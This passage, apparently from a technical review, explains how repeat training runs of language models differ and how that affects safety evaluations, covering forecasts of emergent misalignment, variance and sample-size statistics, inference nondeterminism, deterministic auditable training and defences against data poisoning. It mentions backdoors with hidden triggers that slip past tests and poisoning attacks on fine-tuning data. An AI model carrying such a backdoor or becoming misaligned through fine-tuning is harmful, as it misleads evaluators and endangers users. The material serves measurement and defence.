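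Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore predict how the whole distribution of outcomes would change. They train a model with many seeds, calculate how removing an example would change the result of each finished run, and shift each result by that amount. The shifted results estimate what repeat runs on the dataset without that example would produce. On a small regression problem about the strength of concrete, the predicted distribution was closer to the results of retraining than the original distribution was.

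A training example can affect how much runs differ from one another without much affecting their average prediction. In an artificial problem with one input, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the runs disagree much more. On handwritten digits, they predicted that removing certain training examples would reduce the variance between runs, and retraining confirmed this. A developer could use this method to find data that make a training recipe less repeatable.

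Variation between seeds may also explain some of the poor results of influence functions. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution of results very slightly, while changing the seed can change an individual result much more. If the shift is a hundredth of the standard deviation between seeds, detecting it reliably takes on the order of 100,000 runs with the example and as many without it. A low correlation between the predictions of influence functions and a few retrained models may therefore be due to noise in the retraining rather than an error in the method.

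Calculating each run's response step by step takes a lot of computation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the response approaches the classical influence function as training settles at a minimum, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. In their concrete experiment, the two had a correlation of about 90% late in training. Influence functions might therefore make the method practical for large models, since researchers have already applied them to language models with 52 billion weights.

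But the distributional experiments used only small networks. The method also relies on a linear estimate for each run, which shifts the old result slightly. If removing an example sends some runs to a different end state, as in the all-or-nothing learning described earlier, the estimate will miss the jump. At a saddle point, where a tiny change can determine which way the weights go, the calculated response can grow without limit.

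### Forecasts from the data

Researchers have also begun to predict harmful side effects of fine-tuning without calculating the steps of a training run. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines the task as estimating, from a dataset and a starting model, how likely each unintended behaviour is after training. The paper argues that neither human annotators nor leading language models can reliably spot the relevant signals by reading the data.

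*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts the probability of particular failures from the training data, the model and the circumstances of the test. It combines two signals drawn from these with the rate of each failure in weaker models trained on other datasets, and with the model's own rate before fine-tuning. The forecasts were significantly better than chance, but base rates alone could achieve that, since some failures are more common than others. More convincingly, the signals helped a content classifier find harmful examples, including some that OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data had missed. Editing real training data according to the signals often reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether this improved the model's actual behaviour.

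*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) instead gives each example a risk score. The score compares how far the example pushes the weights in a direction associated with dangerous answers with how far it pushes them in a direction associated with safe answers. The resulting ranking of examples carried over to models of other sizes and architectures, although its quality depended on the starting model. Such scores can identify suspicious examples, but adding them up would miss effects that appear only when two sets of examples are combined.

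A forecast based on the starting weights can also look more specific than it is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used the first training step to predict how far fine-tuning would move the model's responses to different groups of prompts, then measured the actual movement at six checkpoints in training runs with three seeds. The predicted pattern was fully present by step 20 and did not become stronger later. But predictions for one dataset worked nearly as well for another, so they mostly identified prompts on which the model changes easily and revealed little about the effect of the particular data.

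### Forecasts from the first steps

A forecast that uses only the data and the starting model is the same for every seed, so a developer needs information from the run itself to predict how it will differ from the average. *TuneAhead* (2026) combines statistics about the dataset with signals from short trial runs, but it predicts performance and is not meant as a safety filter. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) compares predictors that use only the dataset, only early loss curves and gradients, or all of these. This design is suited to measuring how much data from the first training steps improves the prediction.

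Training loss can be a useful early sign of emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice generally became more misaligned as its loss on that advice fell, whatever the learning-rate schedule. Loss may be less useful for data with weaker effects, such as insecure code.

Instead of predicting the outcome of a run, a developer can test checkpoints during training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein tested a checkpoint every five steps and found that models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven combinations of model and seed that became misaligned, stopping early prevented misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. But a developer has to repeat the tests for each run, because one seed can become misaligned before the last safe checkpoint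 of another.

There is little evidence on how well any of these methods predicts the result of an unseen seed. Chang and colleagues' measurements suggest a rough limit on accuracy for models with a billion weights. The post-training seed alone shifts the average non-refusal rate by about two points, so even the best possible forecast from the pretrained checkpoint and the data would typically miss by that much. A repeat run with another post-training seed already predicts differences between prompts very well, so a forecasting method would be worth using for that purpose only if it took much less compute than one fine-tuning run.

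## How many runs does it take to measure the spread?

Forecasts cannot yet replace repeat runs, so measuring how much a recipe's results vary requires training with it more than once. Whether this is worth the cost depends on the claim being tested. A company that only wants to evaluate the checkpoint it is about to release does not need other runs, and would do better to spend the money on testing more prompts. But a claim such as "models trained this way refuse 90% of harmful requests" also covers runs that nobody has tested, so one checkpoint provides a sample of only one. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) therefore counts training runs as its unit of replication, and treats several checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run.

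### The layers of variation

A measured score can vary for at least seven reasons:

| Layer | What varies | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Data, architecture, settings | More recipes, if the claim covers several |
| Pretraining run | Starting weights, data order, rounding | More pretraining runs |
| Fine-tuning seed | Order of examples, any new weights | More fine-tuning runs |
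| Choice of prompts | Which prompts the test contains | More prompts |
| Sampled answers | Random choice of tokens | More answers per prompt |
| Serving | Hardware, numerical precision, batch size, software | Tests in several configurations |
| Judge | Wrongly labelled answers | More judges, checks against human labels |

A nested design separates most of these. For one recipe, the evaluator pretrains P models, fine-tunes each of them with F seeds, and gives all P × F models the same N prompts, K times each. J judges label every answer. The variance of the overall average is then roughly

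σ²(pretraining)/P + σ²(fine-tuning)/(P·F) + σ²(prompts)/N + σ²(answers)/(P·F·N·K) + σ²(judge)/J,

where each σ is the standard deviation that one layer causes by itself. More runs do not reduce the prompt term, because all the models share the same prompts, and more prompts do not reduce the first two terms at all. If the evaluator spreads the tests over several serving configurations at random, their effect becomes part of the answer noise. With a single configuration, any effect is a constant shift that these data can't reveal. (The formula also leaves out the tendency of some runs to do better on particular prompts, which matters little for an average over hundreds of prompts.)

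The evaluator estimates the layers from the bottom up. The variance between models that share a pretraining run, minus the answer noise, gives the fine-tuning variance. The variance between the averages of different pretraining runs also contains σ²(fine-tuning)/F, so the evaluator subtracts that to get the pretraining variance. If new prompts are hard to find, the evaluator can resample the existing ones with replacement (the bootstrap). *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) combines bootstrap samples with repeat training runs to test whether both contribute equally to the spread.

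With few runs, the subtraction can give a negative variance. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which splits up the variance of scores that language models give to other models' answers, sets such results to zero, as is usual. A layer set to zero was too small to detect but may still have an effect. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the variance between judges was larger than the variance between repeat generations for all five models tested (0.95 versus 0.27 for one of them).

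In Chang and colleagues' 150 models, adding pretraining runs reduces error more than adding post-training seeds. Their figures imply that the average non-refusal rate has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points from the pretraining run and 2.1 from the post-training seed, with sampling adding at most 0.2. Three pretraining runs with one post-training seed each reduce the typical error from 3.44 points for a single model to 1.99, but three post-training seeds on one pretraining run would reduce it only to about 3.0. Even an unlimited number of seeds on that one run would leave an error of 2.7 points.

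That error is large enough to reverse conclusions. When Chang and colleagues compared two pretraining datasets using one model trained on each, the ranking was the reverse of the one given by six-model averages in 23.4% of cases. The judge adds uncertainty too. After the check against human labels, the 95% interval for the average non-refusal rate in their audit still ran from 23% to 32%.

### A worked example

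The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that repeat runs of a recipe differ with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. An evaluator tests one of them once on each of 500 prompts, and it refuses half. The standard error from the limited number of prompts is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.2 points. The two errors are independent, so their squares add:

| Plan | Calculation | Total error (points) |
|---|---|---|
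| One run, 500 prompts | √(3.4² + 2.2²) | 4.1 |
| One run, 5,000 prompts | √(3.4² + 0.7²) | 3.5 |
| Three runs, the same 500 prompts | √(3.4²/3 + 2.2²) | 3.0 |

Adding two runs reduces the error more than using ten times as many prompts, and with a single run, no number of prompts can bring the error below 3.4 points. The figure for three runs is slightly too high, because part of the 2.2 points comes from randomness in the sampled answers, which are new for every run, so it partly averages out. If the model refused each prompt exactly half the time, all of the 2.2 points would come from this randomness, and the error for three runs would fall to 2.3 points.

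Real tests differ in which source of error is larger. On Kirouane and Petrocheilos' Greek benchmark, having only 1,000 questions implies an error of ±3.4 points, but variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), the two errors were about equal. Scores on a measure of text overlap had a standard deviation of 0.62 to 0.97 points across seeds. Resampling the test set gave a 95% interval 1.7 to 2.0 points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about half a point.

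The seed hardly matters for some abilities. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, although one case in ten had a gap of 0.160 or more. An evaluator therefore needs a few pilot runs on the chosen measure before deciding how to divide the budget.

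### How precisely a few runs measure the spread

A pilot of two or three runs gives only a very rough estimate of the spread. The middle column below gives standard statistical intervals, which assume that the results of repeat runs follow a bell curve. The last column applies to rare failures.

| Number of runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one | 95% upper bound on the failure rate if no run fails |
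|---|---|---|
| 1 | no estimate | 95% |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 14% |
| 59 | 0.85 to 1.2 | just under 5% |

Three runs can show that a recipe's results vary, but the true spread could be anywhere from half to six times the measured spread. Ten runs measure it to within a factor of two, and 20 to within about 50%.

A developer who trains many similar models can pool them to estimate a common spread. Two runs on each of ten recipes give as much information about it as eleven runs on one recipe. This works only if the recipes have the same spread, which they may not. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) studied how evenly speech models perform across groups of speakers. On one measure, the number of seeds needed to detect a given difference fell from five to one when the training data grew from 460 to 960 hours.

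Two simple rules follow for comparing recipes. If the standard deviation between runs is σ, the difference between two single runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of √2 · σ. It exceeds 1.96 × √2 · σ, or 2.77σ, in only 5% of cases. With σ = 3.4, two single runs therefore have to differ by more than 9.4 points before the evaluator has good reason to blame the recipe. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, the evaluator needs about

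15.7 · σ²/Δ²

runs of each recipe. For σ = 3.4, that is 8 runs each to detect a difference of 5 points and 46 each for 2 points. The formula treats σ as known, so an evaluator who has to estimate it from the same runs needs somewhat more.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* uses the same two rules. For differences between accents, it calculates that 94 seeds are needed per configuration, which it describes as "more than anyone will train". Its figures rest on six runs, and it warns that they are accurate only to an order of magnitude. That margin of error is about right, because the required number of runs depends on σ², and six runs can underestimate σ by a factor of 2.5.

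### Rare bad runs

A standard deviation is a poor guide to rare failures. Suppose that one run in twenty loses most of its refusals and the others are all alike. There is a 77% chance that five runs will include no failures and show no spread. The evaluator should therefore define a failed run in advance, for example as one that refuses fewer than 80% of a fixed set of harmful requests, and count failures separately from the average.

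If a share p of runs fail, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound in the table:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When no run fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate that would produce at least one failure 95% of the time. The bound is 45% after five runs without a failure and 14% after 20. It takes 59 such runs to bring it below 5%. If one of 20 runs fails, the bound is 22% instead of 14%.

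With a single run, the bound is 95%, no matter how many prompts the evaluator used. A million safe answers can show that one checkpoint rarely misbehaves on similar prompts, but they are evidence about only that run.

The runs also have to be independent at the stage of training that the claim is about. If twenty fine-tuning runs from one pretrained checkpoint all pass, the 14% bound on the failure rate applies to further fine-tuning of that checkpoint. The twenty runs count as only one if the developer pretrains again, because they all share the same pretraining run. The bound also covers only failures that the test can detect, so a model with a hidden trigger would pass if no test prompt contained the trigger.

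Runs that break down during training also belong in the count. The Nepali study and *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), which compares pretraining methods, each report that one of their repeat runs diverged. Such a run produces no usable model, so it can be sensible to exclude it from an average, but omitting it from the report would make the recipe look more reliable than it is.

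### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

Some prompts are hard for almost every model. If two models answer different prompts, one may do better simply because it got the easier set. If they answer the same prompts, the evaluator can take the difference on each one, and much of the variation in difficulty cancels:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B).

The more the two models succeed and fail on the same prompts, the larger the covariance and the smaller the error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that when two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, an unpaired difference must be about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging several answers to each problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang also found that in most tests, once the comparison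 is paired, the randomness of the answers contributes more noise than the choice of questions. Sampling more answers per prompt is therefore often an easy way to reduce the error.

A significant paired difference shows that two checkpoints perform differently, but the difference may come from their seeds rather than their training recipes. In the Nepali study, an item-by-item comparison on the overlap measure clearly separated the weakest of the three small models from the other two, but the wider intervals that accounted for seed variation separated none of them.

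Two models can have the same average refusal rate but refuse different prompts, so an evaluator who retests a retrained model should report how many prompts went from refusal to compliance, how many went the other way, and the net change.

Rankings of attacks can change too. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of attack templates whose success rates differed by 10 to 20 points on a given model. The order reversed 2.2% of the time on a model that differed only in its post-training seed, and 25.3% of the time on a model from another pretraining run on the same data. A list of the most dangerous attacks on one checkpoint may therefore need retesting after pretraining is repeated.

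#### Correcting for noise

To use Chang and colleagues' correction for random answers, which divides a correlation by √(ρₐρ_b), an evaluator needs the reliability ρ of each model's measured rates. Estimating it takes three steps:

1. Split each model's answers to every prompt into two halves, such as the odd- and even-numbered ones.
2. Calculate each prompt's rate in each half, and correlate the two lists of rates. Call the result r.
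3. Calculate ρ = 2r/(1 + r), because rates based on all the answers are more reliable than rates based on half of them.

If r is 0.90, ρ is 0.947. For a typical pair of models from one pretraining run, the correction raised the correlation from 0.933 to 0.985, close to the maximum of 1. For a typical pair from different runs, the correlation rose from 0.771 to 0.813. Noise therefore explains most of the disagreement in the first pair but only a small part of it in the second.

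If rates measured from 20 answers per prompt have a reliability of 0.95, rates measured from one answer per prompt would have a reliability of only 0.49, and two identical models would correlate at about that level. With one answer per prompt, the evaluator also cannot split the answers and so cannot make the correction.

The method assumes that the errors in the two models' rates are independent. If a judge misreads the same phrasing in both models' answers, the shared error makes the models look more alike, and the correction does not remove it. Chang and colleagues checked for this on 1,200 answers. With the judge's labels, the correlation was 0.203 higher for models from the same pretraining run than for models from different runs. With human labels, the difference shrank to 0.156 but was still clear.

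### One changed token during generation

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable token, does not always remove answer noise. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described a test in which Horace He and colleagues asked a model of 235 billion weights 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

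The cause is again rounding, but it arises differently than in training. When a model only generates text, the same batch of requests normally gives exactly the same numbers. But a server processes many users' requests together, and the batch size changes with the traffic. When it does, the software splits up the sums differently, which changes the last digits of the results. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can reverse their order and change the rest of the answer.

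Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving software has begun to adopt such operations. They do not make results match across different types of GPU, a problem that *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses.

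Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so small differences have more opportunity to affect the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the batch size and the number and version of GPUs can change these models' answers and accuracy. Across 12 configurations at temperature zero, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and output length varied by up to 9,000 tokens.

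Numerical precision also affects how much the output varies. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) compared a batch of 1 with a batch of 32 on three prompts. In a common 16-bit format, a token changed within 4 to 14 steps on all three prompts, and most of the text after it differed. In 32-bit arithmetic, no token changed within 128 steps. The researchers had selected the prompts by how close the leading candidates for the next token were, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in general.

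#### Is this chaos?

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to the numerical form of a prompt and compared two copies of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, run at temperature zero. In about 90% of cases, the copies at first wrote the same tokens, and the gap between their internal states stayed small or even shrank. The gap jumped when the copies first chose different tokens. Jaca and colleagues interpret this as a signature of chaos, but the growth was not smoothly exponential, and they could not obtain a robust overall Lyapunov exponent. The results are good evidence of sensitivity, but a near-tie between two tokens would produce the same jump without any steady rate of growth.

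In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) measured positive finite-time exponents in models with up to about 70 billion weights. But each model's next input in these experiments was an average of all possible tokens, weighted by probability, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Jones notes that ordinary generation, where the model receives its chosen token as the next input, is a different system.

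Jones's tests of actual answers are more useful to an evaluator. When an ordinary model solved 256 school mathematics problems at temperature zero, changing the batch layout changed 2.3% of its answers. For three reasoning models with sampled answers, it changed between 10% and 22%. All of these changes occurred on problems where the model hit a length limit in at least one of the two tests. In all 477 cases where the model finished within the limits both times, the answer stayed the same. So the text may diverge widely without changing the answer, and a tight length limit can make a model look much less stable than it is.

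Average scores usually vary less between runs than individual answers do. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), up to 9.3% of the results on school mathematics problems changed between runs of the same test, compared with none or almost none on short classification tasks. But the scores from three later tests of one mathematics prompt were within 1.4 percentage points of each other (62.3%, 63.7% and 63.3%).

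For most purposes, an evaluator can treat these differences as part of the answer noise and sample several answers per prompt. Two models under comparison should run on the same hardware, at the same precision and with the same software, or a difference in serving may be mistaken for a difference between the models. Exact repetition is still useful for an audit that has to reproduce a particular answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that fixing the batch shape is not enough for this, since scheduling, precision and software version can also change the result. An answer that depends on a near-tie is arbitrary even if the server repeats it exactly.

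### What published reports state

Most published comparisons use very few runs. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* describes repeat seeds as uncommon in pretraining comparisons, and cites two comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion weights that ran each method once. It uses three seeds for nearly all of its main pretraining results. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* mostly uses three to five seeds for its specialised models with up to 64 million weights, but some of its results for models with 7 billion weights come from single runs.

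Three runs can support a conclusion if the effect is large. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained two kinds of model with three seeds each, and the worst run of one kind beat the best run of the other on every measure it reports for this comparison. If the two kinds were equally good, a given kind would take the top three places by chance one time in 20, and ranks alone cannot give stronger evidence than that with three runs of each.

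Error bars on released models usually don't measure the spread between training runs. Wang points out that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models gives 95% intervals of around 7 points on HumanEval, which reflect the number of problems in the test, not variation between training runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* makes the same criticism of published work on speech models, including its own team's. If a developer's system card, the document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests, covers only the released checkpoint, its results don't measure this spread either, though they are adequate for a claim about that checkpoint.

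Good reports state what their error bars measure. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) gives standard deviations over three or four seeds and notes that these are not confidence intervals. It also notes that all runs of the last training stage started from the same earlier model, so their spread leaves out variation from the earlier stages.

An evaluator who can afford only one run should state:

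- that the result applies to one named checkpoint, and whether the developer chose it from several runs or discarded any that failed
- how many prompts and answers per prompt the test used, and how the evaluator selected the prompts
- the temperature, length limit, numerical precision, hardware and serving software
- which judge labelled the answers, and how often it disagreed with people
- which layers of variation the error bar includes, and which it leaves out
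- any estimate of the spread between runs from smaller models or earlier recipes, marked as borrowed

For the illustrative model above, such a report might include a refusal rate of 50%, with a standard error of 2.2 points from the choice of prompts and answers. If earlier recipes had a standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs, the report would also state that a second run on the same prompts could easily score nine points higher or lower, and that a single run cannot rule out frequent failures.

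## Can training be made less sensitive?

Measuring the spread between runs takes a lot of compute, so a training method whose runs differ less would be more useful. Runs can differ because of rounding, a new seed or a changed training example, and most remedies protect against only one or two of these.

### Repeating a run exactly

Deterministic training removes the differences that come from rounding. On one fixed setup, it can slow training very little. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists a slowdown of only 2% for Megatron Core, a training library that repeats runs exactly as long as the hardware and the division of work stay the same. Getting the same result on other hardware slows training much more. Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B at between a fifth and a seventh of the speed of an ordinary PyTorch version. Partly for this reason, they trained it on about a tenth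 as much text as the similar OLMo 2 1B, and it does worse on benchmarks.

Rhyner and colleagues found a faster way to get identical results across vendors' chips when training in a 4-bit number format. The chips round intermediate results differently, so fixing the order of addition is not enough. But 4-bit numbers have so few digits that a sum of their products often fits into the 32-bit running total without rounding. For example, a machine with three significant digits has to round 100 + 0.4 + 0.4, but it can compute 100 + 4 + 4 exactly in any order. The program quickly checks which sums are certain to be exact and recomputes the others with slower exact arithmetic. In 200-step tests with an 8-billion-weight model, AMD and NVIDIA chips produced identical weights. Training steps took 12% to 60% longer than in ordinary 4-bit training at the larger input sizes, and up to 77% longer at the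 smaller ones.

Exact repetition lets auditors check a training run. Donaghy and colleagues published a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's state, for every training step. An auditor loads a saved checkpoint, repeats a step on an ordinary computer and compares the fingerprints. Repeating all 80,957 steps on one machine would be impractical, so the plan is for many auditors to check a few each. Undisclosed training data would change the fingerprints, even if it were only the few examples needed to plant a backdoor (a harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off).

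*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a scheme in which the developer trains in higher precision and stores rounding decisions, so that an auditor with another type of GPU can round the same way. This slows training and takes a lot of storage. The auditor also needs the weights, which the developer of a closed model may not want to share.

In reinforcement learning, repeating a run exactly also requires deterministic text generation, because the model trains on its own answers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the overhead of deterministic generation from about 62% to 34%. They also helped extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

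Making training deterministic does not make it less sensitive. In Kwok and colleagues' fully deterministic experiments, changing one starting weight still produced a different network. But if a developer removes one training example and retrains deterministically with everything else the same, any difference between the two models comes from that removal, though the difference may still be large.

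### Algorithmic stability

Algorithmic stability theory gives upper bounds on that difference. Hardt, Recht and Singer's *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) defines a training procedure as ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the expected loss on any test example by at most ε, where the expectation is over the procedure's random choices.

Their main result for convex losses, which have no hilltops or separate valleys, is

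ε ≤ (2L²/n) · (η(1) + η(2) + ... + η(T)).

Here n is the number of training examples, T the number of steps and η(t) the learning rate at step t. L is the largest gradient any example can produce. The result also requires every learning rate to be at most 2/β, where β is the largest curvature of the loss on any example.

The proof compares two runs that make the same random choices on datasets that differ in one example. Each step uses one example, so it uses the replaced one with probability 1/n. When it does, the two gradients differ by at most 2L, which increases the gap between the runs' weights by at most 2Lη(t). At all other steps both runs use the same example, and the gap cannot grow, because a curvature between 0 and 2/η(t) multiplies it by a factor between −1 and 1. The average gap is therefore at most 2L/n times the sum of the learning rates. Multiplying this bound by L again gives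 a bound on the gap in the loss.

Suppose L is 1 and a run makes three passes through 100,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.01. The learning rates add up to 3,000, so replacing one example changes the expected loss by at most 0.06. More data or less training lowers this bound.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, and negative curvature can enlarge the gap at every step. Hardt and colleagues can still prove a bound if the learning rate never rises and stays below c/t at step t, for some constant c. The run probably won't meet the replaced example until the learning rate is already low. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is

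ε ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)).

Whether the bound is useful depends on the product βc. With a million examples, a million steps and βc = 1, the bound is about 0.002 times √(2cL²). With βc = 100 it is about 0.88, which barely restricts a loss that cannot exceed 1.

In large networks βc is probably far higher. At the edge of stability the curvature is about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so βη is at least about 2. If a network is still at the edge of stability at step 1,000, c must be at least 1,000 times the learning rate at that step, which makes βc at least about 2,000. The bound is then close to T/n, which reaches 1 after a single pass through the data. *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD* (2022) argues that measurements of sharpness rule out this kind of analysis for deep networks at any reasonable learning rate.

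A better proof could not improve the general result for a constant learning rate, because for some non-convex losses the gap between the two runs does grow exponentially with the number of steps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) constructed such losses in *Stability of SGD*, using negative curvature as in the earlier hilltop example. These are worst cases, and real networks may behave much better, but proving that would require further assumptions about the loss or the data.

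Several common practices lower the bounds. Hardt and colleagues show that weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, has the same effect as lowering β, and that gradient clipping, which shortens long gradients, lowers L. Averaging the weights over the whole run halves the bound for convex losses. These results concern the worst case, so they do not establish how much the practices reduce churn between real models.

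### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the shape of the loss. Its original purpose was to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use it to limit what an attacker can achieve by changing training examples. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set of possible models,

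P(the model from D is in the set) ≤ e^ε · P(the model from D′ is in the set) + δ.

This ε is a measure of privacy loss, unrelated to the ε of algorithmic stability. The set could contain, for example, all models that fulfil more than half of harmful requests. With δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy. If k examples change, the factor becomes e^(kε). For a recipe that gives a bad model 1% of the time, the pure guarantee works out as follows:

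| ε | Examples changed | Factor | Highest possible chance of a bad model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 4 | 55 | 55% |
| 1 | 10 | 22,026 | no useful limit |
| 8 | 1 | 2,981 | no useful limit |

To train a network with this guarantee, developers usually clip the gradient of every example to a maximum length at each step, so that no example can push the weights very far, and then add enough random noise to hide any one example's contribution. The noise also obscures what the model should learn, so they use very large batches, in which the useful parts of the gradients add up.

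*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest open language model trained this way from the start as of October 2025, which had a billion weights. Google trained it with batches of about 518,000 sequences. The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Changing one sequence could therefore raise a 1% risk to at most 7.4%, and changing two could raise it to at most 55%. For three, the limit exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out. Repeated sequences count separately, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times.

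Training with differential privacy also reduced performance. VaultGemma answered 52% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 71% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy. VaultGemma's overall results were similar to those of GPT-2, which was about five years older. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap. A developer can instead pretrain a model normally and apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, but then the guarantee does not cover the pretraining data.

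The protection may be better in practice than the formula suggests. Ma and colleagues designed attacks on small private models. The attacks worked if the attacker could change enough examples, but not as well as the theory allows. This could mean that the true protection is stronger, or that better attacks exist.

Differential privacy limits how much the distribution over runs can shift when one training example changes, but it does not determine which model a particular run produces. A program that ignores its data and returns random weights has perfect differential privacy, with ε = 0, and its results are unpredictable. In real private training, the added noise also increases the variation between repeat runs. If a recipe gives a bad model in 1% of runs, a strong guarantee keeps that share from rising much when one example changes, but it does not help a developer whose run produces a bad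 model.

The probabilities also hold only if the noise is random. Once the seed is fixed, changing one example could turn a good model into a bad one without violating the guarantee. Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the data and the training algorithm but not the noise. A developer who also wants a reproducible run would have to keep the seed secret at least until the training data are final. Publishing it afterwards could still expose private data.

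### Voting over separate parts of the data

A guarantee for a particular set of trained models is possible if many models vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and use the answer that most of the models give. Adding or removing one example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the leading answer has V₁ votes and the next has V₂, the result is certain to survive k such changes if

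V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

The factor of 2 appears because a vote that moves from the leader to the runner-up narrows the lead by two. If 15 of 20 models choose one answer and 5 choose another, the lead is 10, and changing any four training examples cannot change the answer. This holds however chaotic each model's training is, because the proof already assumes that a changed example moves its model's vote from the leader to the runner-up.

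The proof requires the other 19 models to stay exactly the same. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore specifies a deterministic training procedure, which confines the effect of a changed example to one model. If the developer retrained all 20 models with new seeds, any number of votes could change.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) improves the guarantee by adding a second round of voting. Every model chooses between the two leading answers, so models that preferred a third answer also count. On standard image datasets, this raised the share of images with a guaranteed correct answer by up to 3 or 4 percentage points.

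Language models are harder to protect, because changing one token changes the context for all later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore distinguish two guarantees: stability, which means that no token of the answer changes, and validity, which means only that the answer does not become one of a specified set of harmful answers. Validity is easier to ensure and often more relevant.

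They first tested validity for an AI agent that has to call the right software tool. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a billion-weight model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the group call a different tool. The group chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. But an answer took 150 seconds on one GPU instead of 0.3, because all 500 models had to run. With enough GPUs, the models could run at the same time, which would remove the delay but not reduce the computation.

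Guarantees for whole answers are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker also trained groups of 20 models on human preferences between helpful and harmless answers. For OLMo-1B with ordinary voting, the first token was guaranteed to stay the same in 95% of test cases if one fine-tuning example changed, but in only 46% if nine did. The guaranteed part of the answer averaged about six tokens for one change and half a token for nine. A run-off vote raised these averages to about eight tokens and just under one. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so a flaw in the shared pretrained model could affect all 20 votes.

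Voting protected better against actual attacks than these worst-case figures suggest. When Ghitu and Wicker used a published attack to manipulate 10% of the preference data, it succeeded at most 49% of the time against a single model, compared with 6% against the corresponding group.

### Averaging several runs

Developers who don't need a formal guarantee can average the predictions of several models, which is called ensembling. Averaging K independent runs divides the standard deviation due to the seed by √K, so halving it takes four runs. *GRAIN* (2026) describes ensembles as the most reliable remedy for instability in fine-tuning, but one that requires more training with each added model. Users also have to run all the models for every answer.

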